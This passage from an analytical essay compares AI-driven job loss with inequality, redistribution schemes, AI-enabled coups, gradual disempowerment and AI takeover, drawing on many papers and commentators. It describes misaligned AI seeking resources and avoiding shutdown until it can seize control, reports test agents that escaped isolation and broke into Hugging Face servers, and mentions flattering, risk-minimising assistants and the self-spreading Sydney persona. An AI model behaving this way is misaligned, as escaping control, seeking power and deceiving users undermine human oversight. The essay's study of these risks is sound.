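Losing their property would also usually harm owners less than losing wages would harm workers. A worker who loses her wages may be unable to buy food, while a billionaire who loses 99 percent of a $1 billion fortune still has $10 million. For most owners, the loss would be relative disempowerment unless the state also imprisoned or killed them, as states have sometimes done. If an elected government took the shares and paid the dividends to everybody, most people would be better off. If a dictator took the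 shares, workers would be no better protected than before, because he would need them as little as the old owners did.

An AI-enabled coup is a separate risk, and it could come before mass job loss. AI would have to replace only the soldiers, officials and engineers whose refusal to cooperate could stop the coup, so a country could lose its democracy while unemployment was still low. Workers would then lose their votes, and most owners would lose the protection of the courts at the same time.

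## Comparison with inequality, and whether redistribution is enough

Most economists who study AI and work worry that AI will widen gaps in income and wealth, and don't write about coups or confiscated companies. They think governments already know how to respond to wider gaps: tax the people who gain, support the people who lose, and train workers for the jobs that remain. On this view, job loss from AI is like recessions and trade shocks, in that societies survive them even though they ruin many lives.

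### What most economists expect

On July 13, 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, published a statement called "We Must Act Now". They wrote that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, and could then change the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. They named large-scale job displacement as a risk and much higher living standards as an opportunity, and called for "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer AI towards complementing people (reproduced in MIT Stone Center, *We Must Act Now*, 2026).

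The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised the statement, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's official announcement, *We Must Act Now* (2026). Close to 1,800 people had endorsed it when Forbes (2026) wrote about it. Lichtenberg reports that the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic signed, and Korinek is on leave at Anthropic. The short statement proposes no particular tax or programme and doesn't mention political power, perhaps because it had to be acceptable to people who disagree about both.

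People could sign without expecting mass unemployment. Daron Acemoglu, who signed, had estimated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. He told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, that AI would probably displace 10 percent of jobs within the next decade. In the United States that would be about 16 million jobs, or some 130,000 a month, which is less than a tenth of ordinary monthly layoffs. The total would be about eight times the number of jobs lost to Chinese competition, and those earlier losses were enough to change how people voted.

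Other economists expect less. beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026) reports the results of a June 2026 *Wall Street Journal* survey of 16 leading economists. Eight expected AI to cause no net change in the number of jobs, five expected a net loss and three a net gain.

In all these forecasts most people keep working, so governments can still tax wages, and training can still lead to a job. Governments that want to narrow income gaps can do so through taxes and transfers, as Finland's does. Training is the weakest of the usual remedies, because displaced workers have often suffered lasting losses. But the rest of the mainstream answer is sound if AI complements people, as the signatories hope.

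### Why inequality could grow without limit

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel consider what would happen if AI replaced people instead. They start from Thomas Piketty's argument that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next, because rich people save more of their income and earn higher returns on their savings. In Piketty's account, only strong redistribution or a shock, such as a war or an heir who squanders everything, interrupts this growth.

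Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. When rich people accumulated more capital, each unit of it earned less, because extra tools are of little use without extra workers, and labour became scarcer and better paid. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. This limited how much accumulation could increase inequality. Robots that need no human operator would remove that limit, because they stay useful however many there are. Owners' share of income could then approach 100 percent.

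Suppose one family has $1 million and another has $100,000, and both live on their investments. The richer family spends a smaller share of its returns and has access to better investments, so its wealth grows by 8 percent a year while the poorer family's grows by 5 percent. After a century, the poorer family has about $13 million and the richer one has about $2.2 billion. The richer family started with 10 times as much and now has 167 times as much, although both are far wealthier. A third family that started with nothing and cannot find work still has nothing. Today it could earn wages, and the other families' investments would help to raise them.

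About a quarter of Americans are in the third family's position, with no wealth or with debts greater than their assets. Many others own little besides a house. The richest 1 percent of Americans own 54 percent of the public shares held by households, and the poorer half own 1 percent. Ordinary investors can't easily buy into private companies, whose share of American corporate capital has grown from 8 to 19 percent since 2000.

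Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient for income might settle at about 0.95 if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. If the rich kept saving at higher rates and earning higher returns than everyone else, the coefficient could rise above 0.95.

Gaps between countries would also stop closing. Poor countries have caught up by combining underused workers with imported machines, which would no longer help if the machines didn't need workers. Oil and minerals would not make up for this soon, since natural resources account for only about 5 percent of world income.

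Trammell and Patel conclude that a steep, progressive, worldwide tax on capital would be "essentially the only way" to prevent extreme inequality. They would also tax large inheritances heavily, because people seem to care less about the money they leave behind than the money they spend themselves. A tax on land and minerals would harm growth less, but it couldn't raise more than those resources earn.

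They admit that the tax on capital would lead people to save less, which permanently slows growth in an economy that grows by building more machines. Owners could also move their money. An investor with equal amounts in two countries might respond to a tax increase in one by putting all new investment into the other. At a return of 5 percent, she would need more than eight years to have twice as much in the low-tax country as in the high-tax one. At a return of 100 percent, she would need about seven months. A tax haven that attracted enough machines might outgrow the rest of the world, and then nobody could pressure it to cooperate.

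### The main replies

The economist Brian Albrecht doubts both the prediction and the remedy. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he argues that labour's share of income falls to zero only in an extreme case, where either machines are perfect substitutes for people in everything or owners keep accumulating capital forever. Owners will keep accumulating only if one more machine always earns enough to cover its loss of value and reward them for waiting. If AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value each year and savers want a 3 percent return, machines must earn 33 percent a year however many there are. Otherwise accumulation stops, perhaps when capital receives 70 or 80 percent of income.

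An economy in which workers received a fifth of national income would still be very unequal. But workers would have something to live on, and their total pay could rise if output grew enough.

Albrecht also argues that workers would end up paying the tax. Suppose savers insist on a 5 percent return after tax. If the government takes half of the return, nobody will build a machine that earns less than 10 percent before tax. Firms then have fewer machines, and wages fall. A worldwide tax stops owners from moving their capital abroad, but it doesn't stop them from consuming it. The argument is strong while people still earn wages, but it leaves out what workers would receive from the tax. And once wages have almost disappeared, the tax can't reduce them much further.

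Another economist, Tom Holden, pointed out that people care about what they and others can consume, so governments could tax consumption instead of capital. A flat tax on spending, with the revenue shared out equally, wouldn't discourage saving. Trammell and Patel accepted much of this in a note they added in January 2026. They still prefer to redistribute capital, because otherwise a few people would own all the means of production and have the "real power" that comes with them. Those owners would still decide what the robots build, even if their spending were heavily taxed.

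Ben Thompson doubts that ownership would matter so much. In *AI and the Human Condition*, published in his technology newsletter Stratechery, he argues that if machines can do everything, everyone can have everything. But even when there is enough for everyone, people who can't pay may go without, as the Bengal famine showed. Thompson also argues that people will go on paying for human company, art and conversation. He points out that 81 percent of Americans worked in farming in 1810 and about 1 percent did two centuries later, and that nobody could have imagined the new jobs.

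Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with Thompson that inequality by itself isn't the problem. In *Dos Capital*, he says he would happily live in a world where other people owned galaxies if he could enjoy his own much smaller fortune in peace. He argues that a very small tax could keep everyone in comfort as long as the public could enforce it, but that if people without capital had no leverage, anything they received would be charity.

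### Money or power

Mowshowitz's condition suggests a way to distinguish inequality from something worse. A harm that a transfer of money would remove is inequality or poverty, however severe. But if the people who pay could stop, and nobody could make them resume, the recipients face another harm that the money doesn't remove.

Alaska shows how the test works. The state has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, vetoed about half of the money, which cut each payment from an expected amount of about $2,050 to $1,022. A state senator sued, but the Alaska Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that the dividend needs a yearly appropriation like other spending. Voters had more effect than the lawsuit. Walker withdrew from the 2018 election when he was far behind, and the winner had promised full dividends. Even so, the legislature has mostly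 paid less since then than the old formula would require.

Alaskans could punish the person who cut their dividend, and most had wages as well. For people in a fully automated economy, the dividend might be their whole income. If they also had no vote that counted and no work to withhold, they would depend entirely on the payer's goodwill. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls this condition *domination*. His standard example is a slave whose master happens to be kind. The master may never mistreat him, but the slave has to live knowing that he could at any time.

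Jess Whittlestone makes a similar argument in *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*. She starts from Senator Blumenthal's misunderstanding of Altman and suggests that job loss and extinction may be more closely related than they sound. If AI did nearly all the work, she argues, people might become so powerless that they had little control over the resources they need to survive. A basic income would give people without jobs enough money to live, but ensuring that they also have power is a different problem, and she thinks few people are working on it. She calls her suggestions quick thoughts and says she is neither an economist nor a political scientist.

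Her argument depends on how closely power is tied to work. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper about the legal status of AI systems, takes the opposite view, that people will keep the power to vote, choose representatives and regulate AI, and can use it to redistribute the gains. That is true as long as officials and security forces act on election results. According to the intelligence curse argument, they might have less reason to do so. An AI-enabled coup would not need their cooperation.

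Trammell and Patel don't think power has to come from work either. People can have power because production depends on them or because they can do a lot of damage. AI might give more people the power to do damage, for example by making biological weapons easier to build. They hope for arrangements that give ordinary people enough of this power to demand a say but not enough to wreck the world. They compare power to physical fitness, which people used to get from work and now get at the gym.

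This seems much less safe than a strike, because a released virus can't be called off the way a strike can. If every citizen could build one, the government would also have a strong reason to monitor all of them. Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher whose objection Mowshowitz reports, thinks the threat wouldn't work at all, because people's share of useful military force would shrink along with their share of the economy.

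A standard theorem in economics says that, under certain conditions, a government can reach any efficient outcome by redistributing wealth and then leaving the rest to markets. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) adds rights of autonomy to the goods that people can hold, and finds that the theorem may not hold if no amount of wealth can replace some of those rights. Institutions then have to protect those rights directly. Mathematics can't establish whether such rights exist, but many people would say that the right to vote is one, since most countries forbid selling votes.

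The test doesn't give a clear answer for pensioners, children and severely disabled people, who already depend on others to defend their claims. Whittlestone suggests that people concerned about those already at the margins of society could work with people concerned about humanity as a whole, since both want to know how someone can have power without being economically useful.

Money could mostly solve the problems of wages below subsistence and customers who can't afford to buy. It could only partly solve unrest, because it would not satisfy people who wanted elite positions, such as a failed lawyer who hoped to become a senator. Lost leverage, seized property and control by AI systems are problems of power.

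### What each remedy would do

The table applies the test to the main remedies. Several of them would work well together, and none closes every pathway.

| Remedy | Pathways it could close | Pathways it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Falling wages, while people can still do some work better or more cheaply | All of them under full automation |
| Basic income | Wages below subsistence; customers without money; unrest over lost income | Lost leverage; seized property; control by AI systems |
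| Equal ownership of companies, chips and robots | The same as basic income, with a legal claim that is harder to cancel | Much of lost leverage; control by AI systems |
| A personal key to a share of the country's computing power | Lost leverage, if enough people act together | Control by AI systems; low incomes, if a share earns little |
| Roles reserved for people, such as soldier or judge | Lost leverage; coups; illegal seizures of property | Lost wages for everyone without such a role |
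| Slower automation | Slumps and unrest after sudden job loss | All of them once automation is complete |

#### Income and ownership

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares financial remedies across several scenarios. If AI remains a tool, or can do only some essential tasks, inequality rises at first and then falls back towards its old level, because the remaining human work is scarce and well paid. If AI can do every essential task, the owners of physical capital eventually receive nearly all income, because software is easy to copy but the chips it runs on and the robots it controls are scarce.

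In a third scenario, AI systems keep and invest their own earnings, while people run a separate economy that is smaller and grows more slowly. Inequality *among people* may then fall even as AI systems take almost all income, so a government that tracked only the Gini coefficient would think things were improving. The same could happen in a poor country that buys all its AI from abroad, if foreigners take the income. In the last scenario, AI systems ignore human property, and redistribution becomes irrelevant. Growiec and colleagues assume for the rest of the paper that this doesn't happen.

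They find that a basic income alone leaves inequality unchanged, so its effect on inequality depends on who pays for it. This finding is partly a result of how they measure inequality. If one person earns $10,000 and another earns $90,000, giving each $10,000 leaves the gap at $80,000, but the richer person now has five times as much as the poorer one instead of nine times. For someone with no income, the payment would be their entire income.

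They also argue that the payment has to grow with the economy. A basic income of $12,000 is a fifth of an average income of $60,000. After ten years of 18 percent annual growth, the rate in one of Korinek and Suh's simulations, the same $12,000 would be less than 4 percent of the average. It would still cover basic living costs only if prices hadn't risen much.

The choice of tax also matters. A tax on the use of AI models could reduce inequality at first, but Growiec and colleagues expect it to lose its effect as software's share of income shrinks. A consumption tax works better during the transition, but it would miss resources that AI systems used for something other than human consumption. They conclude that in the long run governments would have to tax chips, robots and other capital, or spread ownership of it.

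Spreading ownership is called *universal basic capital*. In one version, large companies transfer some of their shares to a public fund in which every citizen has an equal stake. In theory, a 100 percent tax on capital income, with the revenue shared equally, would give people the same incomes. But the original owners would still own the machines and would have strong reasons to hide profits, move abroad and lobby for smaller payments. With universal basic capital, people's income grows automatically with the capital and doesn't have to be renegotiated every year.

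If people can sell their stakes, ownership will soon become concentrated again. In 1992 Russia gave each citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold their vouchers cheaply because they needed cash, and managers and a few investors ended up with most of the valuable companies.

Individuals could own machines directly. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) includes a thought experiment in which the government gives each household an AI worker that earns exactly what the household's own labour used to earn. If AI workers were instead distributed in proportion to wealth, a household with ten times as much wealth would get ten times as many. Giving each household one AI worker solves the income problem completely, but only part of the power problem. A nurse can refuse to work for a government she despises, but her AI replacement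 might keep working against her wishes if its manufacturer or the state could override her instructions.

Wide ownership would also give most voters a reason to oppose a seizure, but that protects them only as long as their votes count.

#### Keys, reserved roles and delay

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, proposes a direct remedy for lost leverage. Each citizen would hold a key to a share of the country's computing power and could withhold that share, much as workers can withhold labour. If 260 million American adults held equal shares, one person's refusal would have no effect, but a boycott by a tenth of them could switch off a tenth of the country's AI.

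Like strikers, key holders who lived on the rent from their share couldn't boycott for long without savings. A more serious weakness is that their leverage would depend on chips being designed to need keys, whereas dockworkers have leverage because nobody else is there to unload the ship. A government or company could build chips that work without keys. The system would therefore need inspectors whom the public could trust and who could find every large data centre.

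Whittlestone proposes reserving some jobs for people, perhaps in politics, infrastructure and parts of the economy. Korinek and Suh's "nostalgic jobs" would keep wages up, but Whittlestone's aim is for humanity to keep power. A government that wanted to protect incomes would reserve jobs that employ millions, such as teaching and nursing, while one that wanted to protect people's leverage would reserve jobs whose holders can stop a coup or halt the economy. The United States has about 1.3 million active-duty troops and fewer than a million police officers, so the jobs that matter most for leverage might employ only 1–2% of workers.

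Those few would have power over everyone else, including people with no job. Choosing them by lot for short terms would help. Juries already work this way. A judge could decide faster alone, but many countries keep juries partly so that the state can't imprison people without the agreement of ordinary citizens. But juries also show that a role reserved for people can shrink even while the constitution still guarantees it. Only about 2 percent of defendants in American federal criminal cases went to trial in 2022, and about 90 percent pleaded guilty. Human soldiers could likewise stay on the payroll while drones did the fighting. A country that kept people in its army might also lose to one that replaced them.

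Slower automation would give workers time to move and governments time to pass laws, so it would help most with slumps and unrest. "We Must Act Now" goes further and calls for steering AI towards complementing workers. Trammell and Patel call a programme to keep labour permanently scarce "hopeless". They argue that if growth keeps raising wages, the reward for inventing a machine that replaces workers will keep growing too, until someone invents one. This is convincing about what markets would do, but laws sometimes stop people from selling things that would be very profitable, such as human kidneys. A ban on replacing workers would be difficult because it would have to hold in every major economy.

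A tax on each automated job, which Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas favour for other reasons, would slow automation within one country. Growiec and colleagues describe a more ambitious plan by Thomas Larsen and others at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Countries would agree to cap production of robots and computing power, confine AI-run industry to special zones, and auction tradable permits. The revenue would go to the public as a "Citizen's Dividend". Growiec and colleagues see this as equivalent to a capital tax that pays for a basic income, but harder to evade because companies pay before they build anything.

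Under the cap, a few companies would still own the machines, and people would still depend on a payment they couldn't produce for themselves. But the cap would limit how far the owners or the state could get ahead of everyone else while it lasted. It would require rival governments to inspect one another's factories for years, and the officials who issued the permits would become some of the most powerful people in the world.

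## Comparison with loss of control to AI systems

Every remedy for job loss, from job training to a cap on robots, depends on AI systems respecting human laws and property. Many AI safety researchers' main fear is that they won't. In the standard account, a company trains a very capable system that turns out to be *misaligned*, meaning that its goals differ from what its developers intended. Money, computing power and protection from being switched off are useful for almost any goal, so the system tries to get them. It behaves well until people can no longer stop it, then takes control.

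AI could threaten humanity before it displaces any workers. Holden Karnofsky argues in *Technological unemployment AI vs. most important century AI* that people are too quick to treat unemployment as the next problem and wilder dangers as much further off. They tend to imagine AI outcompeting low-skilled workers decades before highly skilled ones, which he suspects comes from assuming that AI will find the same things easy and hard as people do. A system might be able to design a deadly virus before it could do everything a hotel cleaner does.

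In the summer of 2026, when the economy was close to full employment, a group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped its control. OpenAI believed it had isolated the agents, but they worked out how to message one another, got online and spent days breaking into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This fell far short of taking over a country, but it is evidence that AI systems can escape control long before they replace most workers.

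### How people could lose control without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control even if no AI system tried to take it. They make six claims:

1. Economies, cultures and states mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep them that way deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and also simply by being needed for their labour and thought.
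3. If machines replace people, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Economies, cultures and states already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI could pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. A failure in one of the three makes failures in the others worse.
6. If they all fail together, people could become unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

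The influence people have from being needed is easy to overlook, because nobody has seen an economy without it. Kulveit and colleagues use the example of coffee. Nobody had to campaign for it, because farmers, shippers and baristas supply it to earn money, and customers can pay for it because they earn money too. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of American output, and workers have received about 60 percent of income for over a century, so human wants and abilities drive most of what the economy does.

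Competition could change this even if nobody wanted it to. A firm whose managers checked every decision would lose business to one that let AI decide. People would also stop learning skills that they expected machines to take over. If nobody trains as an accountant because AI will soon do the work, companies eventually have to use AI, whether or not it is better than human accountants.

Ideas depend on people too, because people have to learn them and pass them on. An idea that ruins its followers therefore tends to die out with them. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and have only a handful today. If AI systems wrote, spread and read most of the world's texts, a harmful idea could flourish without any human followers.

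Kulveit and colleagues give an early example of an idea that spread easily among AI models, though nobody planned it and it did little harm. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody, hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations online, where they became part of the text that later models learned from. A few lines of prompting could then make even an unrelated model from Meta behave like Sydney.

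Kulveit and colleagues largely agree with Drago and Laine about states. They add that autocratic governments in South Korea and Taiwan had to educate their workers, which helped bring democracy roughly two generations later. They also worry that if AI systems drafted and interpreted most legislation, the law could become so complicated that citizens would need an AI system to tell them what the rules were.

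Kulveit and colleagues argue that even a healthy state's attempt to correct a failing economy can move the problem instead of solving it. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people come to rely on the government for income just as it stops depending on them. The companies could meanwhile use their profits to influence politicians and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades.

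Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that none of this requires AI systems to disobey, revolt or collude. He thinks the argument also needs an assumption that the paper doesn't state explicitly, that owners will let their systems act without supervision because those who insist on supervising will lose to those who don't.

### From lost influence to extinction

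People could lose control while still living comfortably, an outcome that Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. Suppose people direct 95 percent of all spending and AI systems direct 5 percent, and that human-directed spending grows by 3 percent a year while AI-directed spending grows by 25 percent. After 20 years, people would be spending about 80 percent more and most statistics would show a boom, but people's share of all spending would have fallen to 28 percent.

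Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America. Modern tools have helped Indigenous artists produce more elaborate work and reach more people, yet their cultures have little influence on the countries around them. If all of humanity ended up in that position permanently, Kulveit and colleagues would count it as an enormous loss of potential, even if nobody's standard of living fell.

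Absolute disempowerment would begin with rising prices for land and energy, as in Moravec's scenario. As people's share of spending shrank, firms would have less reason to make things that only people need, or to maintain the supply chains for food and medicine. Machine thinking would cost very little, so people might have unlimited entertainment and friendly AI companions while they struggled to pay for food. By then they might also be unable to change the laws or defend their property, and no other country could rescue them because the same thing would be happening everywhere.

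The step to extinction is the least convincing part of the argument. A very rich economy could support everyone with a tiny fraction of its output. Everyone would die only if no one with a meaningful share of the world's resources were both willing and able to pay that small amount, or if some side effect of industry killed people regardless of their wealth.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, thinks such side effects are likely. He has estimated a 50 percent chance that humanity gradually hands control to AI and dies out as a result, through pollution, exhausted resources, war or a combination of them. In most of these cases, he expects the last people to die between 2040 and 2050. This is one person's judgement, and Kulveit and colleagues give no probability of their own.

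### Whether unemployment and extinction are the same problem

Katja Grace (2026) argues in *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same* that people are wrong to treat unemployment and extinction from AI as separate worries. She starts from the usual argument for extinction, in which companies build AI agents that do everything better than people, let them act independently, and fail to give them the right goals. People would then find it harder to get resources and use them for their own ends.

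Grace calls an AI system deliberately killing everyone a "pretty wild corner case". People usually get what they want by earning wages, investing, making alliances, persuading others and taking part in politics, and AI could beat them at all of these. She finds it implausible that people would be unemployable but still do well at political strategy. She compares asking whether someone worries more about unemployment or extinction to asking whether a driver wears a seatbelt to avoid going through the windscreen or to avoid dying.

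Grace allows for exceptions in which people lose their jobs but survive because AI cares about them in the right way, or an extremely capable system kills everyone before they lose their jobs. She also accepts that losing *only* their jobs would be a terrible upheaval for people but would probably not cause extinction.

Some people who also fear extinction think "unemployment" is a misleading name for the danger. Retired people have no jobs and often live well, and a landowner who couldn't compete with any machine could still live off her land as long as the law protected it. On this view, the danger is more like war, because it comes from AI systems that take land instead of buying it. People own nearly everything today, many of them wouldn't sell, and taking things often costs a much stronger party less than buying them.

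On both views, losing a job doesn't by itself lead to extinction, but powerful AI with the wrong goals could. The views differ on whether AI could ruin humanity without force. Grace thinks it could, "in a trillion small familiar ways". For example, if people chose to sell 2 percent of their remaining land to AI-run companies each year because the offers were good, and never bought any back, they would have 36 percent of their original land after 50 years and 13 percent after 100.

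People might stop selling long before that, or pass a law against it, as some countries already restrict land sales to foreigners. Grace would answer that AI would also be better at lobbying against such a law. Her argument is persuasive if AI systems have goals of their own, because people would then lose their jobs and their influence to the same abilities. But it doesn't make unemployment a *cause* of extinction. One commenter on *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same* thinks the main worry depends on whether alignment is hard. If it is easy, the main worry is that a few developers would control extremely powerful AI.

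The distinction matters for policy. A basic income would help someone who had lost her wages, but it wouldn't stop an AI system from taking her house. Whittlestone suggests that people might be more willing to support bans on some kinds of automation if they were convinced that more than jobs was at stake. That could be true, but people who fear losing their jobs might just as easily dismiss the larger claim as science fiction.

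### Whether loyal AI would protect people

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the Forethought report on coups, sets out many of the main objections to gradual disempowerment in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as rough notes. He doubts that AI systems would end up with the money. If they earn no wages, all income goes to owners of capital, who are human. If they do earn wages, companies can keep making more AI systems until wages barely cover running costs, and governments can tax anything left over. Owners could also let AI invest for them without supervising it, so competition wouldn't force them to give up ownership.

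Davidson makes similar arguments about culture and politics. AI might write nearly everything, but people would still be the ones paying for it, and most wouldn't pay for things that were plainly ruining them. He also finds it hard to see how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of AI companies would lose power if they had truthful AI to warn them, since they are few enough to make a deal. He therefore expects gradual disempowerment to leave power with a small group of people unless AI is misaligned. He guesses that everyone losing power despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

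This criticism offers workers very little comfort. If Davidson is right, owners and rulers keep control and most people still lose their leverage.

Defenders of *Gradual Disempowerment* doubt that legal ownership would give owners much control. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one co-author doesn't expect AI systems to get legal rights soon but does expect them to gain decision-making power in practice, because people will find them hard to oversee. The co-author admits to having little idea what the companies they own shares in are doing. If a whole industry does something harmful to stay competitive, a chief executive who notices can't stop it by changing one company.

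David Duvenaud, another co-author, made a historical comparison in an interview with Robert Wiblin. English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but they mostly missed out on the new wealth it created. Kings went from holding absolute power to being figureheads.

Kings are a poor example of gradual loss, because force played a large part. Parliament's side executed Charles I in 1649 after a civil war, and James II fled in 1688 after a Dutch invasion. Aristocrats are a better example, because factory owners overtook them without anyone having to confiscate their estates. But some of their descendants, such as the Duke of Westminster, are still among the richest people in Britain, so their history is much better evidence of relative than of absolute disempowerment.

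#### What loyal AI would say

Another participant in the LessWrong discussion doubted that people could lose control if each AI system reliably served its user and cost little more than a disloyal one. A user could ask her system whether she was losing power and what to do about it, then work with others who had received the same advice.

One reply, which a commenter calls the "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", is that an AI system that simply follows people's wishes won't make them wiser than they want to be. If someone would rather not question his beliefs or think about the distant future, the system might go along with that, even if he later regretted it. Developers could build a system that pushed people towards wiser choices, but it would no longer simply be following their wishes.

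People who listen to good advice would still keep some influence. If only 1 percent listened, humanity might end up with a hundredth of the control it could have had. That would be a huge loss but not a total one, and those who listened could help others.

Loyal AI systems may be loyal to institutions rather than individuals, because companies and government departments may use most of the powerful systems. A tax office's AI, for example, could serve the office faithfully without serving taxpayers, or even the minister in charge.

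Much depends on whether keeping humans in control reduces a country's wealth once or slows its growth every year. Suppose two equally rich countries compete, and only one requires that people have the final say. If that country loses a tenth of its wealth once, and both then grow at the same rate, it will keep 47 percent of their combined wealth. But if it grows by 25 percent a year while its rival grows by 30 percent, its share will fall to 31 percent after 20 years and 12 percent after 50. Critics of the gradual disempowerment argument tend to expect a one-time loss, such as a delay to make AI safe. Defenders of the argument expect a continuing loss, because checking what AI does takes time even if the AI is loyal.

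#### Law, correction and time

A reader's comment on the Effective Altruism Forum's page for *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that laws could protect people from AI. Society is already far stronger than any individual and could easily rob or kill her, but most people don't fear this because the law protects them. This is a fair answer to the claim that weaker parties always lose everything. But the police and judges who enforce the law today are humans who need its protection themselves. AI systems would need some other reason to enforce it.

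A commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* thinks the answer is *corrigible* AI, meaning AI that helps people notice and correct its mistakes. Such a system could keep people in charge if they used it. The economist Tyler Cowen, whose response Mowshowitz discusses, assumes people will own and therefore control all AI systems. Mowshowitz replies that many owners will deliberately give up control of theirs.

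Davidson also expects people to have time to respond. A takeover or a coup might be impossible to reverse by the time anyone noticed it, but a gradual process would let people study the problem as it developed, with powerful AI to help them. He therefore thinks most work on the problem can wait. Mowshowitz is much less hopeful. He says "gradual" might mean only a few years, and that stopping people from using AI would be even harder than stopping companies from developing it.

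*Why do we need social singularity?* points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment tend to assume that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. That assumption looks too strong. Many American local governments restricted data centres in 2026, when most people still had jobs and had lost little influence to AI. Local restrictions may only move construction elsewhere, though, and Kulveit and colleagues worry that countries which hold back will fall behind.

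Davidson tries to make the best case for the scenario himself. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs, and hundreds of smaller firms that sell adapted versions of their systems. The most competitive systems are slightly misaligned but don't seek power. People who profit from them come to believe that AI should be free to pursue its own aims, even pointless ones, and that nothing 20 years away is worth worrying about. They prefer assistants that flatter them and play down the risks. More careful people keep investing, but they are a shrinking minority.

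He found this more convincing than he had expected. He still doubts that AI would stay slightly misaligned for long, because millions of AI systems would be working on the problem for years. Those systems would be either loyal enough to help solve it or disloyal enough to cause a more ordinary takeover.

### What researchers can measure

Unemployment and inequality would be poor measures of disempowerment. Growiec and colleagues found that inequality among people could fall while AI systems took nearly all income. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of national income separately from the shares of labour and capital, the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes, how much popular culture people still create, and how complicated laws have become. They say researchers don't yet know how to tell useful help from a harmful loss of influence, or at what point that loss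 would become irreversible.

Loss of control to AI can be hard to detect even in a single field with clear chains of command, such as the military. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that people might not notice small losses of control over military AI until they had already given up their authority. It calls for a formal definition of this disempowerment, which it suggests could help researchers track changes over time and spot the problem before the worst harm occurs.

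*Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the AI might distort users' view of reality, lead them to judgements that weren't really their own, or get them to act against their values. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were serious cases, but these were more common when people asked about relationships and lifestyle. At a rate of one in a thousand, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 100,000 serious cases daily.

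Following an AI's advice doesn't count as disempowerment in that study unless it leads to one of those three harms, just as a patient who follows a good doctor's advice hasn't lost control of her life. *Who's in Charge?* links its findings to the larger scenario by suggesting that teams of people and AI will compete with unaided people before AI competes alone. If the teams work faster but express values that their human members don't hold, important work could drift away from what people want. The conversations are evidence that this can happen to individuals, but they don't establish that it is happening to companies or governments.

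### How the dangers compare

In the table, "technical alignment" means that AI systems reliably do what their developers or users intend. The speeds are rough judgements because most of these events have never happened.

| Danger | Cause | Likely speed | Warning signs | Could people reverse it? | Would technical alignment prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages below subsistence | Machines do nearly all work more cheaply | Years, perhaps with a sudden fall | Pay falls while output grows | Yes, if somebody pays for support | No |
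| Lost leverage | States and firms no longer need people | Years or decades | Governments ignore votes and strikes | Hard once machines replace police and soldiers | No, and it could make repression easier |
| Mass unrest | Many people lose work quickly and have few alternatives | Weeks to years | Riots and attacks by displaced workers | Usually | No |
| Lost customers | Layoffs cut spending before other buyers replace it | Months to years | Sales fall during mass layoffs | Yes, usually within a decade | No |
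| Seized property or an AI-enabled coup | Machines obey a ruler or a few insiders | Days to months | Emergency powers; hidden loyalties, if testers find them | Seizure often; a coup perhaps not | Only if the machines also refuse unlawful orders |
| Gradual disempowerment | Competition rewards people who let AI decide | Years or decades | People approve decisions they can't follow | Yes at first, perhaps not later | Disputed |
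| AI takeover | AI systems with the wrong goals seize power | Days to years | Deception or escapes during tests, or none | Probably not | Yes, if it works for every powerful system |

Technical alignment would do most to prevent a takeover by AI systems, but it could make some of the other dangers worse. For example, a ruler who could trust armed drones completely not to turn on him would no longer need human soldiers, who can refuse orders.

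A gradual loss of control could be as permanent as a takeover, but it could also be reversible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost real influence and have no realistic way to regain it. By that definition, a country that let AI run its tax system but could still replace the AI after an election would not be permanently disempowered. It might become so later if people no longer knew how to collect taxes and elections no longer changed anything.

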